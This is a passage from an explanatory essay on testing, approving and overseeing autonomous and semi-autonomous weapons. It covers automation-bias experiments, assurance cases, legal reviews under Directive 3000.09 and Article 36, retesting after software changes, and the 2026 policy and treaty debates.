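The best-known case of an operator catching a malfunction involves a warning system rather than a weapon's own controls. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Petrov relied on knowledge that wasn't in the software, but he later admitted that he had not been certain.

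Operators can also prevent harm by firing when the evidence is unclear. On 25 February 1991, Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, aboard the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact that looked much like an American attack aircraft returning with its IFF off. He judged that it was an Iraqi missile, and his ship shot it down. If he had been required to wait for certainty, the missile might have hit an American battleship.

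People remember these cases because the decisions turned out well. An officer who dismissed a real warning for similar reasons would appear in the accident record instead. To find out how often operators are right, researchers need to record every decision, whatever the outcome.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experimenters can measure how well operators catch malfunctions because they know when the machine is wrong. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to do simulated flying tasks while monitoring gauges that were always correct. Half also had a computer aid, which failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions about six others.

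The aid made students less likely to notice a problem. Those who had it responded correctly to 59 per cent of the six unannounced events, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though it contradicted gauges they knew were reliable.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. Many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. If people misremember real accidents in the same way, investigators need recordings as well as witnesses, which the Vincennes case also suggests.

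Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain tested people who redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight, and found that performance fell once they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. Too little work causes distraction. In a four-hour simulation by Cummings and colleagues, people supervising several uncrewed vehicles had to act only once every 10 to 30 minutes, and were distracted for almost half the session. Four of the five best performers were still distracted for more than a third of the session, so brief, well-timed checks may work better than demanding constant attention.

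Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge. A short introductory course might therefore increase automation bias if it made operators familiar with the software but not with its mistakes.

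A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues examined lethal decisions more directly, in two experiments with 558 people. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one was marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave random advice, and when it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it.

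This result is alarming, but participants had no second source to consult. If someone has forgotten a picture and believes the machine has a record of it, accepting its advice is reasonable. The experiment shows how easily unreliable advice can replace a person's correct memory, but it did not test how often an operator would ignore a second camera or a radio call.

In other experiments, people relied too little on automation. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an aid that made fewer mistakes than they did. Given the choice, most students had their reward depend on their own answers rather than the aid's. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster.

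None of these participants faced a real missile, and most were not soldiers. Real operators have more training and more reason to care, but they are also under more stress. The experiments may also make faults easier to catch by presenting them often. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for objects such as tools missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Faults in a fielded weapon should be rarer still, so operators on a quiet night watch would probably catch a smaller share of them than participants do in a busy one-hour experiment.

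### Which remedies work?

Some of the best evidence is for training operators on failures. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested 24 people on a simulated process plant with an automatic diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. Skitka and colleagues found that people taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but did not miss fewer events when the aid gave no warning.

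The Patriot's history is consistent with those modest results. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and crew members still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no counts from before and after the changes, so his report doesn't show how much crews improved.

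Displays of uncertainty can help people decide when to trust a machine. In a 2009 experiment by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, 24 people used a simulated rifle sight that identified friendly soldiers by their transponders and labelled anyone without a working one "unknown". Participants who knew the label's reliability adjusted their decisions to it more appropriately than those who did not. The Patriot crew faced a similar problem, because their system treated the Tornado's missing reply as evidence of a missile.

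John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had pilots in a simulator use an aid that diagnosed ice on an aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence rise and fall had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong response than those who could not. Such a display works only if the confidence is accurate, and a weapon's classifier may report inaccurate confidence when the mix of targets changes or something new appears. A crew that sees "98 per cent missile" over a false track may be even less likely to question it than if the display showed no confidence.

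Adding a second person does not reliably improve detection. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed as many unannounced events as people working alone, and were just as likely to follow wrong instructions. Both members of a crew usually look at the same display, and each may assume that the other has checked it. The three groups involved in the F/A-18 shooting had separate posts but still reinforced one another's mistake.

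A second check adds little when the same display misleads both people, just as a second program adds little when it shares the first one's weakness. The second person should use a different source, such as a flight schedule or another type of radar, and make a judgement before hearing the first person's answer. They also need the authority to stop the shot. During the Gettysburg incident, people had useful information but did not give an order based on it in time.

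Good laboratory evidence supports shorter watches. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four during the last. Alternating half-hour watches with rest prevented most of the decline. However, information can be lost at each handover. A fresh operator would not have known that the Gettysburg's IFF had failed unless someone had reported it. Commanders could schedule handovers for quiet periods and require the outgoing operator to list every known fault.

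Unannounced drills make rare faults more familiar and measure how many the operator catches. Airport security scanners already do this by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into an image of a real bag. Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback could reduce misses when targets later became rare. This suggests that drills could help weapon crews, but it does not show by how much.

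If a crew faced one simulated fault a week and caught 27 of the first 30, its measured detection rate would be 90 per cent. With so few drills, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent. Pooling results from many crews would narrow that range but could hide a few crews that performed badly.

The drills should include realistic attacks in which the machine is right, because a crew that stopped every engagement would catch every fault. In the earlier veto example, stopping more than about 0.6 per cent of sound engagements caused more deaths than the veto prevented. Instructors therefore need to count both missed faults and sound engagements that the crew stopped.

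A simulated missile on a live console could cause a real launch, and a real missile could arrive during a drill. An independent interlock should block firing throughout the drill, and another weapon should cover the same area. If no other weapon is available, holding the drill in a simulator is safer, even though the crew will then know it is a test.

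## Approving the weapon and keeping it verified after changes

The official who has to approve the gate turret receives proofs about its code, results from its trials, and records of how often its operators caught simulated faults. Each covers a different part of the weapon. An assurance case connects them by stating what the team claims about the weapon and why the evidence supports those claims.

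### An assurance case for the turret

The claim has to name a particular use, because the turret may be safe in one place and dangerous in another. The team could write:

*On the desert road outside the base, in daylight and clear air, with a trained operator consenting to each burst, a turret running software version 4.2 will fire at someone the operator did not approve in fewer than 2 of 1,000 engagements. It will fire within 0.7 seconds of a valid press in at least 99 of 100.*

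| Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires only at the approved track | A model check, a proof of the consent function, and 2,995 trials with late, lost or misnumbered messages and no failures | All of this assumes that a track number stays with one person |
| A track number stays with one person | 600 trials in which people crossed close to the target, with no failures | Testers ran no trials in dust |
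| The operator can end a burst | Tests of the independent relay with the main software frozen | The screen is 0.4 seconds late, so some rounds will leave first |
| The gun fires when the base needs it | 299 timed trials, none of them late | No trial had more than ten people in view |

By the rule for failure-free trials, the evidence in the first row limits the failure rate to 0.1 per cent, and the evidence in the second row limits it to 0.5 per cent. These limits add up to 0.6 per cent, three times the rate the team claims. The claim holds only because people rarely cross close to a target on this road. If the guards' records show that people do so in 1 engagement in 10, track mix-ups add at most 0.05 per cent and the total limit is 0.15 per cent. At a border crossing where people do so in 8 engagements in 10, the total limit would be 0.5 per cent and the claim would fail, even with the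 same gun and software. Each limit has 95 per cent confidence, so the team can be at least 90 per cent confident in the sum, provided that the guards' records are right.

An assurance case can become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod that misjudged the danger of such a fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An official can guard against this by asking someone outside the team to try to refute the claim, starting with the last column of the table.

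### What a legal review needs from the testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of people in war, applies when a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

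The reviewing lawyer asks whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its user can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The lawyer can answer the last question for a rifle from its design, because the soldier chooses the target, but for a weapon that chooses its own targets, the answer depends on how often its software is wrong. The lawyer therefore needs to know the recognition and false alarm rates for each condition, the expected mix of military and civilian objects, the area and time of the search, and how the weapon behaves when its link fails.

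A single accuracy figure would mislead the lawyer, because false alarms rose from 2 per cent of the alerts from the turret's vehicle classifier to about half when most of the traffic was civilian. The lawyer might accept automatic fire at vehicles on a road full of military traffic but would have strong grounds to reject it on a mostly civilian road. Article 36 lets a state find a weapon lawful in some circumstances and restrict its use to those.

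The law does not set a permitted error rate. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Only the commander planning a particular attack can judge that, so a reviewer can at most say what the commander will need to know. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review or let outsiders check it, so other countries usually cannot tell how demanding it was.

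### Two senior reviews

Directive 3000.09 requires a policy decision in addition to the legal one. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

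Before development, the officials review the design and plans to check that the weapon would let people exercise appropriate judgment, keep its engagements within the intended time and area, and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check for realistic test plans and a preliminary legal review.

Before the Department of Defense fields an autonomous weapon, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Operators must have adequate training and a readable display. The department also requires a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A lawyer must have completed the final review.

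The gate turret is semi-autonomous because its operator approves each target, so it needs neither senior review. It must still meet the directive's testing requirements. If the team added an automatic mode, the turret would need both reviews, because the exemption for base defence covers only materiel targets and the turret fires at people.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of risk but sets no numerical standard, so the three officials have to decide whether 0.15 per cent is low enough.

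The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Later figures do not seem to be public. Without cases to examine, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews stop bad weapons or mostly encourage developers to stay within the exemptions.

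Congress has since included a section headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. According to the entry's summary, the section also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

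### The directive in late 2026

The 2023 edition still appears to be in force. No update seems to be public as of early December, three months after the White House's deadline, though an unpublished one may exist.

The June order gives some idea of what an update might contain. The White House wants AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also wants the directive to respect the chain of command. The order does not tell the Pentagon to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the update could drop it and still comply. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* forecasts that the change could be radical.

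An earlier memorandum, from January 2026, caused some confusion. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and directed officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Human Rights Watch said that the memorandum "apparently" removed a requirement for human judgment. It may have changed other policies, but it does not seem to have cancelled the directive, which the White House still treated as current policy five months later.

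The targeting doctrine approved in April describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, but also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them, NDTV reports. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Guns such as the Phalanx do select targets in automatic mode, so the statement can be accurate only if "AI" excludes their older software. The doctrine describes how forces expect to fight, and a weapon built to fit it would still need approval under the directive.

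### Fewer people to check

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, be cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He also ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere.

The cut matters for autonomous weapons because the directive makes DOT&E responsible for approving operational test plans for major programmes, setting standards for the data that units collect after fielding, and deciding how much testing a changed weapon needs. The armed forces must still test weapons that DOT&E does not oversee, but in those cases the organisation that wants the weapon also judges the results. DOT&E still published its report for the 2025 fiscal year. No public study seems to have measured whether testing now misses more faults, and any increase could take years to appear.

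A GAO report published on 14 October 2026 found a similar shortage elsewhere. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, KJZZ reports. The division that helps projects follow the department's principles for responsible AI had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring after fielding is one of the things senior reviewers are supposed to verify.

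Pressure for speed is also growing. In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told approving officials to treat delay as a risk. The armed forces may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November as a "corrected copy", according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

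Reusing good test results is sensible because drones are a real danger to bases, and repeating an identical trial for another service wastes time. But it can be hard to decide what counts as the same use. A net-firing gun that is safe at a desert base might drop drones onto a crowd at an airport. Officials also have an incentive to approve requests, because they must sign an explanation for any refusal and send it to a central task force. ExecutiveGov describes no similar duty for approving one.

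### Which tests to repeat after a change

Under the directive, engineers must test any change to a fielded weapon to make sure the change has not degraded critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states (conditions the weapon can be in) and test each one as DOT&E directs. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

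The turret's model has five modes, so there are 25 possible moves between modes, counting a mode's return to itself. Adding an automatic mode would raise the total to 36. The team would have to decide whether to permit each of the 11 new moves, then test that the software follows those decisions. One new move takes the turret from automatic to "consent given" if the operator switches back during an engagement. The software might then treat a target it had picked itself as one the operator had approved.

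For other changes, engineers trace what depends on the altered part.

| Change | What it could affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers correct a word on the operator's screen | Only the display, if it runs separately | Automated tests and a check of the screen |
| Developers retrain the classifier | Any label, including labels that used to be right | Image tests for each condition, confidence checks and crew trials |
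| Engineers switch to a new compiler | Machine instructions and timing everywhere | All automated tests, plus timing and fault tests on the turret's own computer |
| The army moves an unchanged turret to a border crossing | Assumptions about crowds and dust | Field trials, the assurance case and the legal review |

The case in the last row is easy to overlook because the software's version number stays the same, but the directive covers it. An approved autonomous weapon needs new senior reviews if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

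After any change to the code, engineers can replay recorded scenes through the old and new versions and compare the results. If the versions produce different results on 14 of 10,000 scenes, engineers can examine all 14. This is an easy way to find unexpected side effects. But a recording cannot show how people would have reacted if the new version had turned the gun sooner, so some live trials are still necessary.

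AI tools now write some of the changes. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These rules keep someone accountable but do not make review faster, so a tool that writes ten times as much code could leave reviewers with ten times as much to read.

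### How fast a fix should reach the guns

The software correction reached Dhahran a day after the Scud struck. Skipping tests would have saved time, but a hurried fix can introduce a worse fault.

Suppose an army has 200 turrets, and a newly discovered fault gives each one a 1 in 10,000 chance a day of firing without consent. The army should expect one such firing every 50 days. If testing the fix takes ten days, it should expect 0.2 firings in that time. Now suppose that an untested fix has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault that causes such firings ten times as often and goes unnoticed for 20 days. That fault would cause about four firings, and 5 per cent of four is also 0.2, so on these figures neither testing the fix first nor skipping the tests is better.

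A temporary workaround can justify waiting for the tests. If crews can avoid nine-tenths of the danger by restarting the software every morning, the expected harm from waiting falls to only 0.02 firings. The army should therefore send the workaround the same day, with an exact instruction such as "restart every 12 hours", and test the fix properly.

Installing the fix on a few turrets first is also worthwhile, but it provides limited evidence. If ten turrets run for a week without a failure, this shows only that each turret's daily failure rate is probably below about 4 per cent. Such a trial can expose a fix that crashes the computer every morning, but it will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 days.

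Each turret should report the software version it is running, and the programme office should count a fix as delivered only when every turret has reported the new version. Crews need a way to return to the previous version if the new one malfunctions.

### What to record, and when to suspend the weapon

After a wrong engagement, investigators need to reconstruct what the sensors detected, what the software output, and what the operator saw and did. For the turret, that means recording the camera pictures, track numbers, labels and confidence values, the screen, every press and release, the state of the link, the firing current, and the software version and settings.

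The recorder has to store both when the camera took each picture and when that picture reached the operator's screen. If the marker jumped from an armed man to a farmer just before the operator pressed the button, the delayed screen would still show it on the armed man, and the turret could shoot the farmer. A log of camera times alone would show the marker on the farmer when the operator pressed the button, so investigators might wrongly blame the operator.

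Storage is rarely a good reason to discard this evidence. Two video streams, each at 5 megabits a second, take up about 108 gigabytes a day, or a little over 3 terabytes a month, which fits on one ordinary disk. The recorder should receive data through a one-way connection so that a fault in the recorder cannot disturb the gun. American forces kept recorders off their Patriots in 1991 because they worried about this kind of interference.

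Commanders should settle the rules for suspending a weapon before anything goes wrong. If a turret fires without consent, they should suspend every turret with the same software until engineers know the cause, because the others probably have the same fault. If a part breaks, the problem may affect one gun or many, so they should have the rest inspected. An inspection of this kind found ten sheared pins in South Africa's guns.

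Less serious events need a threshold for investigation. If the turrets together normally mix up two people's track numbers twice a month, chance alone will produce six or more mix-ups in a month only about once in five years, so six is a reasonable threshold. If the true rate tripled, the count would reach six in just over half of all months, so the army would usually notice within two or three months.

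Suspension also leaves people undefended, so commanders should consider whether switching off only the automatic mode, or only one software version, would remove most of the danger. The person who decides should not work for the programme that built the weapon. To lift the suspension, engineers should reproduce the failure, correct it and show that the same conditions no longer cause it. If they cannot reproduce it, the weapon should return to service only under tighter limits.

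### Should the law require human control?

All of these procedures assume that a state may field an autonomous weapon if its evidence is good enough. Critics want treaty limits that no amount of national testing could override.

According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the ICRC's main concern is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. The law requires people to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, which is hard to do for an attack they cannot foresee. The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch argues that machines lack the judgment and compassion these decisions need, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing that no person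 intended.

Supporters of the present system, including the United States, reply that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that states should enforce it through legal reviews and testing. They add that software could spare civilians if it made fewer mistakes than tired or frightened soldiers. The argument is sound if states test honestly and refuse weapons that fail, but the tests and reviews are usually secret.

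Officials who cite speed and jamming argue that an operator may have no time to approve a shot, or no link for doing so. This argument is most persuasive for missile defence, where the ICRC's proposal might still permit automatic fire because the targets are objects. Drones that keep looking for vehicles without a link are a harder case. A lorry is an object, but striking it will probably kill the people inside, so a ban on targeting people would need to be explicit about whether it covers crewed vehicles.

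Requiring human approval would not by itself prevent the mistakes in the accident record, since a crew approved the shot at the Tornado. A useful rule would have to specify what the operator needs, such as time and independent information. A treaty would also need a way to check compliance. If a gun has manual and automatic modes, inspectors could not tell from its hardware which one its crew uses in combat.

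Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, took a narrower position in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and would endanger troops as well as civilians. He did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently, and he offered to help make the technology more reliable. His claim concerned large general-purpose models, so it does not apply directly to a small network that steers a drone for its last few hundred metres.

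The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and commanders, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It labelled the company a supply chain risk. An appeals court later upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The White House's June order sided with the Pentagon on the general question by requiring that no company be able to block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects troops from a supplier switching off a tool in wartime, but it also removes one outside check on whether the tool is reliable enough, so the government's own tests matter more.

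More weapons will probably need such tests. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027 to build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At their Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, but did not agree that it would be legally binding.

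Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week.

Under the compromise, a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states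 in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Human Rights Watch accused the conference of putting off the problem.

Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime. The experts could recommend a binding protocol in 2028, but under the same consensus rule, any country that opposed one this year could block it again.
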